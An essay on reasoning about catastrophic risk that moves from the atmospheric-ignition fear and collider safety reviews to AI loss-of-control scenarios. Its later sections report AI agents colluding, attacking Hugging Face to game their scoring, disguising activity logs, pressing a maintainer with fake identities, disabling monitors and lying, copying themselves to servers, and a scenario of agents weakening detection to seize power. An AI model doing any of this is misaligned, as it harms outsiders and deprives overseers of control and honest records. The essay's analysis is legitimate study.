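In 1942 a group of physicists in Berkeley was working out whether an atomic bomb was possible. Most of the air is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. One of the physicists, Edward Teller, feared that the bomb would start such reactions, and that their heat would cause more of them until they spread through the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the laboratory that built the bomb, took the idea so seriously that he went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

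Hans Bethe, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on how stars burn, checked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. In an interview printed in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), he calls the idea "absolute nonsense" and says he found the reaction "incredibly unlikely".

A fire spreads only if it gains energy faster than it loses it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation for air in a 1946 report. For each temperature, they compared the energy that nitrogen reactions would add with the energy that hot air would lose. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which take energy from the nuclei and radiate it. Air is so transparent to this radiation that the energy would escape without keeping the reaction going. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists assumed the nuclei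 would react practically every time they collided, which exaggerates the danger.

Even on that assumption, the air always lost more energy than it gained. The margin was smallest at around a hundred billion degrees, where losses were still about 1.6 times gains. A bomb would also have to heat a large volume of air to that temperature, which is thousands of times hotter than the centre of the sun. By the report's figures, this would take more than a thousand tonnes of fissile material, all of it burned up, whereas the first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

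The three physicists still couldn't exclude some more complicated way for the reaction to spread, and they asked for further work. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons whom Horgan quotes, says other physicists redid the calculation in 1951 and reached essentially the same conclusion. In the 1970s another group found that a runaway reaction would require a bomb of 200 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the ocean contains.

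Physicists didn't need a probability to take Teller's fear seriously or to dismiss it. They took it seriously because he had described a mechanism that physics didn't obviously forbid, and they dismissed it once the calculation showed that the mechanism would fail. Jonas's rule would also have allowed the test, because the calculation showed that the danger was not well-grounded.

But the people building the bomb were also the ones who judged it safe, and they did so in secret. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the report remained classified until 1973. It was written a year after the first test of July 1945. Bethe said the answer was absolutely clear before then, but Wellerstein suspects he later played down how much concern had remained.

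### Compton's three in a million

The story first included a probability in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. According to Adrian Kent's retelling in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of igniting the planet was greater than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

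Neither version is based on a calculation. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, notes that the 1946 report contains no probability and no result that could be used to derive one. In 2000 he asked Bethe about this through an intermediary. Bethe thought that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. In the interview with Horgan, Bethe also said that Compton had never seen the calculations. Kent still thinks Compton probably did give the number, because Compton never corrected an account that made him appear to have gambled with everyone's life.

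The number is therefore worthless as an estimate, but it may reflect the risk Compton thought acceptable. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a chance of three in a million means about 7,000 expected deaths. Someone might accept that risk to end a war that was killing more than 7,000 people a day. It is much harder to accept if we also count the people who would never have been born.

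### Would a collider destroy the earth?

A particle collider smashes particles together at nearly the speed of light so that physicists can study what comes out. In 1999, shortly before a new collider called RHIC started up at Brookhaven in New York State, newspapers asked whether it might produce something that would destroy the earth. The main worry was strange matter, a hypothetical substance containing a kind of quark that ordinary matter lacks. If a small piece of it were stable and negatively charged, it might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into more strange matter, growing until it had consumed the earth.

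With the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN started up near Geneva in 2008, concern shifted to black holes. Under Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC is far too weak to make one. But some physicists had speculated that space has extra dimensions, too small to notice, and that gravity becomes much stronger at very short distances. If so, the collider might make microscopic black holes. This mechanism was consistent with what physicists knew, but there was no positive evidence for the extra dimensions it required.

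CERN's main answer is that such collisions happen all the time without a collider. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) sets out the argument in detail. Cosmic rays are particles that reach us from space, and some have far more energy than anything in the LHC. Since it formed, the earth has survived being struck by over 30 sextillion cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision, which is equivalent to running the LHC's whole planned programme about a hundred thousand times.

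Ellis and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this argument. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is standing still, so whatever it creates moves very fast and might pass straight through the earth. Two beams that meet head-on can create something slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues reply that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would usually have an electric charge, and the earth would stop a charged one even at high speed. An uncharged black hole could pass through the earth, but not through a white dwarf or a neutron star, which are far denser. Cosmic rays have been hitting those stars too, so if stable black holes could consume a planet quickly, they would have destroyed the stars. Astronomers can see that the stars have survived.

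The report also argues that any microscopic black hole would vanish almost immediately by giving off Hawking radiation, a process that most physicists accept but nobody has observed. It includes the argument from the stars in case that theory is wrong. Like the calculation about the atmosphere, the report tries to show that the danger can't exist, and it doesn't rely on a probability of disaster.

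### Who checked the argument?

Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, finds the history of assurances about collider safety less comforting than the latest argument. Physicists reached the same conclusion each time, but for a new reason. In 1999 they said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that the LHC might. In 2003 a CERN group answered that the black holes would evaporate, and in 2004 a leading expert questioned the theory behind that answer. CERN then commissioned the work that led to the argument from dense stars.

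CERN's management chose the five people who wrote the 2008 report. Four gave CERN as their employer, and Johnson counts the fifth as a CERN physicist too. One of them, John Ellis, later told a magazine that the safety reviews were a "foregone conclusion". He meant that the cosmic-ray argument always gives the answer, but a reader who wants an open-minded investigation won't find the phrase reassuring. But Cowen reported in Science News that twenty scientists from outside CERN had reviewed the report. Its evidence also includes the existence of white dwarfs, which anyone can check, whatever the writers hoped to find.

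People who sued to stop CERN's Large Hadron Collider did badly. A court in Münster relied on CERN's own reports when it rejected one woman's case. Germany's Constitutional Court then refused to hear her complaint because she had not explained coherently how the collider would cause a disaster (*German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world*, 2010). Requiring such an explanation is reasonable, since otherwise anybody could halt any experiment. But particle physicists are the people best able to provide one, or to find a flaw in CERN's argument, and about half of the world's particle physicists do research at CERN.

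### How small a risk is small enough?

Before RHIC opened, two groups of physicists used the survival of the moon and the stars to calculate upper limits on the probability that it would cause a disaster. The true probability could be far below such a limit, so the limit is not an estimate of it. If 10,000 lorries have crossed a bridge safely, we can be fairly confident that the chance of the next one bringing it down is below about one in 3,000, but it may well be zero.

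A group at CERN put the upper limit on the risk from strange matter at one in 50 million over RHIC's ten-year life, and called this "a safe and stringent upper bound". Kent multiplied that limit by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. If the risk were as high as the limit, running RHIC would be at least as bad as doing something certain to kill 120 people, and no government would have approved a collider on those terms. The other group first said that a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", though it would allow 600,000 expected deaths. The group withdrew the remark after Kent objected.

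The leader of the CERN group called it "absurd" to multiply the probability of a collider catastrophe by the world's population. But regulators reason in a similar way about much smaller dangers. Kent cites British rules under which a nuclear waste site should expose the people most at risk to less than a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm each year. He treats this as roughly a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing five people. If killing everyone is worse in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for a collider should be about one in a quadrillion per year. He would lower that limit by another factor of ten million to account for future generations.

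Kent's criticism is sound but limited. He objects that the physicists called a risk figure reassuring without first asking how low it needed to be. They also chose the standard themselves, although everyone else would bear the risk. Kent doesn't claim that RHIC was dangerous, and he says the risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct.

### A tiny estimate and the argument behind it

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that we shouldn't simply adopt that number, because it is correct only if the report's argument is. The authors may have used a false theory, left something out of their model or made a slip in the arithmetic. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

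P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the number in the report, and P(X|not A) is the probability if the argument is flawed. In the example, the report's number is one in a billion, the chance that the argument is flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The first term of the formula is then just under one in a billion, and the second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

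Mistakes are common enough for this to matter. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of at most 8 megatons, but it reached 15 because they had overlooked reactions in one of the bomb's ingredients. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that if all journals checked their medical papers carefully, they would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. The CERN group's argument about RHIC needed around thirty steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong, which is far greater than the risk it was supposed to exclude.

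The physicists' argument was flawed because it inferred safety partly from the fact that the earth and moon still exist. Even if such collisions often destroyed planets, anyone able to consider the question would be living on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this in 2005 and found an even smaller risk, less than one in a trillion a year. By then, RHIC had been operating for five years, relying on the flawed argument.

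The formula is only as useful as our guess at P(X|not A), and Ord and colleagues admit that this is the hardest part to estimate. A good way to think about it is to ask how likely we would consider the catastrophe if nobody had written the report. The table keeps the report's estimate at one in a billion, and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand:

| Probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
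|---|---|
| One in a million | About one in 500 million |
| One in a thousand | About one in a million |
| One in 20 | About one in 20,000 |

Someone who thinks black holes at the LHC were always a wild idea can use the first row and conclude that there was no need to worry. But Ord and colleagues think that anyone who assumes such a low number needs an argument for it, and that in 2008 nobody had provided one for the LHC.

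A second, independent argument for the same conclusion makes it less likely that a mistake will undermine that conclusion. If two arguments share no assumptions and each has a one in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. The LHC report has this strength because its argument from dense stars holds even if black holes don't evaporate. Ord and colleagues also want one team to make the case for safety while another tries to refute it, and *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* proposes much the same.

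Their point applies mainly to tiny estimates. If a report puts a risk at 10 per cent, a small chance that the report is wrong hardly changes the total risk, and a larger chance of error could lower it as easily as raise it. So the formula gives us plenty of reason to distrust an AI company that claims a risk of one in a billion, but none to raise Carlsmith's 5 per cent.

### Antibiotics in animal feed

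European farmers used to mix small doses of antibiotics into feed because the animals grew faster. Pfizer sold one of these antibiotics, virginiamycin. The fear was that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and spread to people, for example through meat, and that related drugs would then fail to cure hospital patients. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union, made up of national ministers, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from feed. Pfizer challenged the ban in court.

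Scientists had evidence for parts of this route. They had found resistant bacteria in animals, and a Danish experiment on live rats suggested that resistance could pass from one bacterium to another in the gut. But nobody had shown that virginiamycin in feed had made a patient's infection untreatable, and the EU's expert committee had advised that there was no immediate risk. In *Pfizer v Council* (Case T-13/99), the Court of First Instance (2002), then the EU's second-highest court, upheld the ban. It held that ministers could depart from the committee's advice if they had adequate scientific reasons.

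The judges held that authorities can act on a risk if the available data adequately support it, even without proving it. *Precautionary Principle*, an article on the court's case law, quotes them as saying that authorities don't need "conclusive scientific evidence" but can't act on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning one founded on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". The judges added that governments can't aim for zero risk, because no scientist can prove that a substance will never do harm.

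The European Commission had taken a similar position in its *Communication on the precautionary principle* (2000), which said that precaution applies when the science is uncertain but a preliminary evaluation gives "reasonable grounds for concern". The evaluation should be as complete as possible and should state how uncertain it is. Politicians then decide how much risk is acceptable. Any measures they take should be proportionate to the level of protection they want, consistent with how they treat similar cases, based on a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and reviewed as the science improves.

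Jonas would have found this too flexible for a danger to all of humanity, but it contains his requirement that a warning have sufficient grounds. The judges also said that a risk assessment should assess "the degree of probability" of harm as well as its seriousness. They didn't ask for a number, and the Council won without one. In later cases the court has moved closer to numbers. *Judicial review of compliance with the precautionary principle from Paraquat to Blaise* argues that the court has followed a "quantitative threshold approach" when someone challenges a regulation as too lax.

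The Council's choice was fairly easy. If a ban proved unnecessary, farmers would go without a growth promoter for a few years, and the ministers could then permit it again. If the danger was real and the ministers did nothing, doctors might lose a medicine for good.

### A "Compton constant" for AI

In May 2025 Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, urged AI companies to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of superintelligence, before building it. He was asking them to follow the example he believed Compton had set. He told the Guardian that it wasn't enough for companies to say they felt good about it. He thought that if several companies published such figures and the figures agreed, governments would find the will to negotiate common safety rules.

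Compton's figure probably had no basis, which makes him a poor model. A company could answer Tegmark's request in the same way, by announcing a small number. But Tegmark's proposal is better than its name suggests, because he wants companies to show a calculation that others can check. He and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attempted one in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had weaker AI models try to supervise stronger ones in games, such as finding a flaw that the stronger model had hidden in a program, and measured how the weaker model's chance of success fell as the gap in ability grew. Tegmark put the Compton constant for a race to build such systems at over 90 per cent. The games provide real data, but using them to estimate the risk to humanity takes many further assumptions, so the result is still a p(doom), based only partly on measurements.

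The physicists could rely on conservation of energy, which was better than a numerical probability. It held whatever else they had misunderstood, so they could assume the worst about nitrogen and still show that the fire would go out. Nobody knows of a comparable law that limits what an AI system more capable than people could do. The collider physicists could also point to billions of years of cosmic rays, but superhuman AI has no such record. People have used existing AI systems an enormous number of times without a catastrophe. This is some evidence about those systems but little about more powerful ones, just as the safety of earlier colliders couldn't show that the LHC was safe. An AI system, unlike a proton, may also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

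The closest thing AI has to a physical limit is a demonstration that a system is too weak to do the harm. If every known route to catastrophe requires a system to work for days without human help, and the system being tested always breaks down within an hour, we don't need to know what it would do if it could continue. This argument can be convincing, but it depends on the testers having brought out everything the system can do, and it no longer applies when the company builds a better system.

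Suppose a company had to meet Compton's supposed standard of three in a million, and it published an argument that its new system is safe. If the argument is flawed, we are left with the median researcher's 5 per cent from the 2023 survey. By Ord and colleagues' formula, the chance of a flaw would have to be below 0.000003 ÷ 0.05, or about one in 17,000. Using the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, the limit would be about one in 1,300. Both limits are stricter than the most favourable retraction rate for medical papers, one in a thousand, and medicine is a much older science than AI safety. The figures are rough, because those surveys asked about AI in general and not about one system. But they show why an argument that is strong enough for a collider might not be strong enough for AI, since we had little reason to expect a collider disaster even without the safety report.

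*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that AI is not unusual in lacking good probabilities, and gives the example of the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. They had no large trials to rely on, only their judgement of the evidence, and managers had to use that judgement to decide whether to launch or wait. This is a good reason to listen to engineers who have evidence, as the *Challenger* engineers did. Seals had been damaged on earlier flights, and the seals were the part that failed. A warning about AI deserves the same hearing if there is equally good evidence for the steps it describes. The lack of a known physical limit on what AI could do is not such evidence, because no known physical limit rules out hostile aliens either.

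## Do scenarios of AI catastrophe count as serious possibilities?

Most warnings about AI catastrophe describe a loss of control, in which systems more capable than people pursue something their developers never intended and nobody can stop them. The scenario has four links:

1. Developers build systems that outperform people at most tasks.
2. The systems' goals depart from what the developers intended.
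3. The systems resist or escape correction.
4. The damage is worldwide and irreversible.

A system has a goal in this sense if its behaviour keeps tending towards some result, as a chess program's moves tend towards checkmate. It doesn't need feelings or wishes.

Carlsmith put probabilities on a similar chain, but a follower of Jonas asks whether there are positive grounds for each link. A group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the broadest survey of those grounds, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February. They concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed to escape human control, but not at levels that would make escape possible. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) took unauthorised action against real organisations in two incidents, both during tests of their hacking skills.

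### Systems that outperform people

AI companies are openly trying to build such systems, and they already use AI for much of the work. Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that AI now writes most of the code at the companies that develop it. By Anthropic's own count, the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. In 2023 the best systems could do only research tasks that take an expert seconds, and now they can do tasks that take an expert hours or days.

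Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton co-wrote the paper with others, including employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, companies that benefit if people think AI is powerful. But the paper also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 can't solve some debugging problems that experienced researchers can, and that models that do well on tests don't always make people more productive at work.

We have to extrapolate from these systems to ones that outperform people at most tasks. In some of the paper's tentative projections, AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. A trend alone is a weak reason to expect this, as the old forecasts about brain-controlled computers showed. Chan and colleagues also describe a mechanism they call an intelligence explosion, in which AI does more and more of the research that produces better AI, until years of progress take months or less.

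Whether that happens depends partly on how quickly discoveries get harder. Suppose AI does all the research, and one round of improvements doubles the amount of work it can do. The next doubling will take more research, because the easy discoveries are gone. If it takes 1.6 times as much, the improved AI will finish in 80 per cent of the time the first doubling took, so progress speeds up. If it takes three times as much, the AI will need one and a half times as long, so progress slows down.

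Economists express this balance as a number, r, which is above 1 if progress speeds up and below 1 if it slows down. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

Limited computing power and long training times could hinder an intelligence explosion. Researchers test their ideas by running experiments on expensive computers. Limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion if those experiments must grow along with the largest AI systems, and nobody knows whether they must. Training a new system can also take three months or more, however good the researchers are. Chan and colleagues think the gains from automation are still below the level that would set off an explosion, but are probably getting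 close to it.

The evidence for an explosion is therefore mixed, but the scenario doesn't depend on one. If progress continued at its recent pace, developers could still build systems that outperform people, though everyone would have longer to prepare.

Yann LeCun disputes this link. He has long argued that language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, won't reach human-level intelligence however large they become, because they don't learn how the physical world works and can't plan reliably. He has also argued that their errors accumulate. If a system has a 1 per cent chance of making an unrecoverable error at each step, it will complete a hundred steps only 37 per cent of the time.

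That calculation assumes the system can't notice and repair its mistakes. AI can complete increasingly long tasks, which suggests that it often can. LeCun may still be right that language models will never match people at everything. But he expects researchers to reach human-level AI eventually by another route, and is working on one himself. His objection is a reason to expect such systems later or in a different form, but little reason to think that nobody will build them.

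### Goals that developers didn't intend

Developers train an AI system by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing its goals directly, and it can learn something they didn't mean to teach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a game. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at finding correct answers.

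Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined how much such experiments prove by assessing 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as deception and resistance to being shut down. Three of the researchers rated each study on whether it measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. They judged loss of control to be "weakly plausible", a phrase that describes the quality and direction of the evidence rather than estimating a probability.

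No study was good enough to support a stronger verdict in favour of any of the eight properties. The most common weakness was that the experiments were too artificial to show how systems would behave in ordinary use. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so the modest verdict is unlikely to reflect a wish to play down the danger. But the review covers only systems released up to mid-2025.

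The incidents of July 2026 were less artificial because the targets were real. In one, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

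Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could trick it into passing them. In their written reasoning, they described the attack as outside their task, but they joined in anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

The other incident took place at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes a hacking challenge that it ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used several fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. Nobody had told it to deceive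 anyone. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that block dangerous behaviour in public versions. Some of its instructions wrongly implied that the challenge had no legitimate solution, though agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly. Seventeen of the 19 actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, and most of those belonged to a single episode, so the actions aren't 19 independent signs of danger. AISI can't tell when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

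In both incidents the agents were still trying to succeed at their task, but they cheated to get a high score, which the developers had meant to reflect skill. This is direct evidence that a trained system can pursue something other than what its developers intended, even when that means attacking outsiders.

It would be an extrapolation to say that more capable systems will pursue lasting goals across tasks and that these goals will conflict with human interests. The agents that risked their own results for the group went somewhat beyond their assigned tasks, but only for a few days.

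The great majority of AISI's runs went as planned. If better training were making systems steadily more obedient, we would have as much reason to expect the problem to disappear as to grow. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find unwanted behaviour that their training rewards by mistake. A few agents can also do harm that the good behaviour of the rest doesn't undo.

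In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) criticise the assumptions behind this link. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that many describe AI as a rival to humanity or credit it with a human-like mind. One paper predicts that AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. They also criticise the case for expecting systems that outperform people, objecting to speculative models of accelerating progress.

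A paper that relies on machines fearing death deserves this criticism. But the July incidents happened whether or not the agents had any inner life, and expecting similar incidents doesn't require assuming one. Bareis and colleagues collected their papers in September 2024, before most of the evidence in this section existed. They also left out books, blogs and other work without peer review, though they acknowledged that such work dominates the debate. Their review is therefore a better guide to the weaknesses of the academic literature than to what current systems can do.

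### Escaping correction

A system with the wrong goal does limited harm if people can switch it off. Researchers have seen some of the abilities that might let a system stop them from doing so, mostly in laboratories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that, when told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In at least one study, researchers presented code to a model as its own, and the model copied it to a new server. But models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computers, and they lost track of their progress on long tasks.

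According to the February report, it was not yet feasible for AI agents to work independently for long periods. Five months later, the agents in the Hugging Face incident kept a shared project going for several days by dividing up the work and handing it on to other agents when their own runs ended.

Experts disagree about whether models know their own situation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that leading models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for "situational awareness" as weakly implausible, though they warn that this rating depends heavily on how strictly they score the studies. They define the term broadly, to include a model's knowledge of what it is, and think that existing studies can't distinguish such knowledge from memorised text. The narrower ability to recognise a test matters more for control, because a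 system that behaved well only when it recognised a test could pass every inspection.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done. In about 7 per cent of the records investigators examined, an agent had disguised at least one action, though these disguises were small, obvious trials. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation adds that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", since their target was the automatic scorer, but human investigators have to rely on the same records.

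Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that they had missed better disguises. There was so much material that they had to leave most of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". People already depend on AI to investigate AI incidents of this size.

People could stop the systems in both incidents. AISI ended all the runs within about an hour of the alarm, and no agent tried to break out of its sealed environment. Hugging Face cut off the attackers on 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents continued to compromise its systems after that date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the research so far as evidence about particular abilities, not as evidence that current systems can cause a full loss of control.

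In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the inference that capable AI systems will be uncontrollable. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories. They argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly and want proof that it is reliable before trusting it with anything important. A system that badly misunderstood its instructions would therefore fail at minor jobs long before anyone let it run a power grid. They also point out that people can control a machine without being sure of its goals, for instance by auditing it, monitoring it and limiting what it can reach.

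The AISI incident partly supports them, because ordinary precautions worked. A human reviewer stopped the harmful code, and general security monitoring picked up the suspicious traffic. But AISI admits that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, and that it didn't reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved. If a government institute that specialises in the dangers of AI can give its agents too much freedom, other organisations can too.

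The comparison with electricity is also weak because slow adoption in hospitals and factories offers little protection if people first lose control of an AI system inside an AI company, where adoption is fastest. And a record of good behaviour in minor jobs is less reassuring if the system can tell when people are checking.

Bareis and colleagues want people to pay more attention to the institutions and infrastructure around AI, and they have a strong point here. The damage an agent can do depends on what people connect it to and which permissions they give it, so companies and governments could make an escape much harder without solving the problem of unintended goals. This suggests that the danger is preventable, though it can still be serious.

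AI might also make control easier. Chan and colleagues note that it could speed up safety research, and that systems might surpass people in a few fields long before they do so in general, which would leave time to respond. But they also report that recent systems have become harder to oversee, and that nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably to supervise other AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that penalising a model for evading oversight may teach it to avoid detection rather than to comply.

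So the evidence doesn't currently support the two outcomes equally. Researchers have observed agents evading limits and disguising their actions, while reliable supervision of systems more capable than people is still a research goal. Expecting evasion to keep improving faster than supervision is an extrapolation, and a few years of good research could prove it wrong.

### Damage that nobody can undo

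Nobody has observed anything like a worldwide, irreversible loss of control, and there is no series of smaller cases to extrapolate from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence. Chan and colleagues suggest that capable systems might form lasting networks outside their operators' computers and act against human interests, which at the extreme could lead to human extinction. They don't describe the steps that would lead to this.

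Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, describes a fuller path in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). In this scenario, agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, weaken the systems meant to detect it, and then bring newer and more capable models into it. As the company hands over more of its work to AI, the operation gains control of how future systems develop. By then, governments and armies may depend on those systems, which could allow the agents to seize power.

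Cotra thinks agents will probably be capable of establishing such an operation within six months. She writes that, compared with known cases of cheating half a year earlier, the July incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That percentage isn't a measurement, because nobody knows how long the path to takeover is. The early steps of the path she describes resemble things the agents did in July, but the later ones, in which armies become so dependent on AI that it can take power from them, are conjecture.

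*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that scenarios in which control is impossible to regain would vary in severity and wouldn't always lead to extinction or catastrophe. For example, an AI system that copied itself around the internet forever, as some computer viruses seem to, might be no worse than an expensive nuisance.

Narayanan and Kapoor extend this objection by distinguishing intelligence from power, since a highly intelligent system could still lack the means to cause a catastrophe. An escaped AI system would need computers and electricity, which people own and can disconnect, and it would face governments and companies with their own AI systems. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain how the system would overcome these obstacles.

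The usual answer is that people control the planet because they are better than anything else at science, planning and organising large groups. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at roughly today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers. If that many systems worked together against human interests, and were better than people at the tasks needed to regain control, people might be unable to regain it.

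This is a reasonable argument, but it is far less precise than the physicists' work on atmospheric ignition. Nobody has a theory of power that specifies how much more capable than its opponents a group of machines would have to be to win.

The strongest case for the opposite outcome is that AI might save humanity from some other disaster, a hope Bostrom partly relies on. This is as conjectural as an AI takeover, and it requires more to be true. Another danger would have to threaten everyone, and stopping it would have to require AI more capable than people. Much of the hoped-for help, such as better vaccines and earlier warning of epidemics, might come from systems that people can still control. Someone who thinks an engineered pandemic is very likely could reasonably judge this comparison differently.

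### A biological attack

AI could also contribute to a catastrophe while doing exactly what its user wants. If someone used it to help make a dangerous pathogen, the harmful goal would come from the user, and the AI wouldn't have to depart from its instructions or escape correction. The mechanism of harm is also familiar, since diseases spread from person to person and past pandemics have killed tens of millions.

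The doubtful step is how much AI would add to the danger. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, an article on a law firm's site, the experts found substantial uncertainty about this because producing such weapons involves practical obstacles. People could also attempt an attack without AI, so by Hansson's test of alternative causes, only the danger AI adds counts against it.

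AI may also help to design vaccines, but Chan and colleagues explain why this may not offset the help it gives to designing viruses. A virus copies itself and spreads without help, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. AI can speed up the design of both, but it can do much less to speed up the delivery and injection of vaccines.

The biological scenario is therefore better supported than loss of control as a way that AI could kill millions of people. But even the worst pandemics on record left most people alive, so the claim that an engineered disease could kill everyone goes beyond the historical evidence, as does the claim that AI could take over.

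### Can an argument support the last link?

Applied to loss of control, the four conditions for a serious possibility give uneven results. People have described how it could happen, and no step contradicts what we know. No reliable estimate shows that it is too unlikely to matter, since even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is only a judgement. The evidence for the separate links is much less even:

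| Link | Best evidence | What remains unproven | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems outperform people | Rapid, measured progress on research tasks | That progress continues and extends to most other tasks | Yes |
| Goals depart from what developers intended | Experiments and two real incidents | That capable systems will have lasting goals against human interests | Yes |
| Systems escape correction | Evasion and disguised records, all within limits | That people couldn't stop a more capable system | Yes, but narrowly |
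| Damage is worldwide and irreversible | A general argument about capability and power | Almost everything | Not on evidence of its own |

Requiring separate observations for every step of an AI catastrophe scenario would rule the scenario out at its last step, but it would also rule out any other danger that can happen only once. By the time anyone could observe machines permanently taking control from humanity, it would be too late to use the observation.

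An argument can serve as evidence if it starts from well-supported claims and its conclusion would be unsurprising if they were true. Suppose AI systems that were better than people at most tasks pursued goals that conflict with human interests, and nobody could correct them. It would hardly be surprising if people never regained control, whereas their regaining it would need an explanation. The story about hostile aliens, by contrast, lacks support for a middle step, and no argument about what the aliens would do on arrival can supply it.

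This defence works only if the earlier links hold in a strong form. The agents of July 2026 were worse than people at many tasks, they pursued a test result, and people stopped them. A small army of such agents wouldn't threaten humanity. Evidence for the weak version of each link doesn't establish a conclusion that follows only from the strong version, so someone who argues from the July incidents to a catastrophe has to give reasons to expect the weak versions to grow into the strong ones. There are good reasons to expect this for capability. There are also some reasons to expect it for lasting harmful goals and successful resistance, but several years of work on supervision and training could remove them.

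A permanent loss of human control therefore counts as a serious possibility, but it has less support than extreme warming, for which scientists have measurements relevant to every step. Human extinction has even less support, because a system in control of the world would also have to kill everyone or destroy what people need to live. So far, the argument that it would do so rests on speculation about goals that no existing system has.

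## What triggers precaution in AI company policies and in law?

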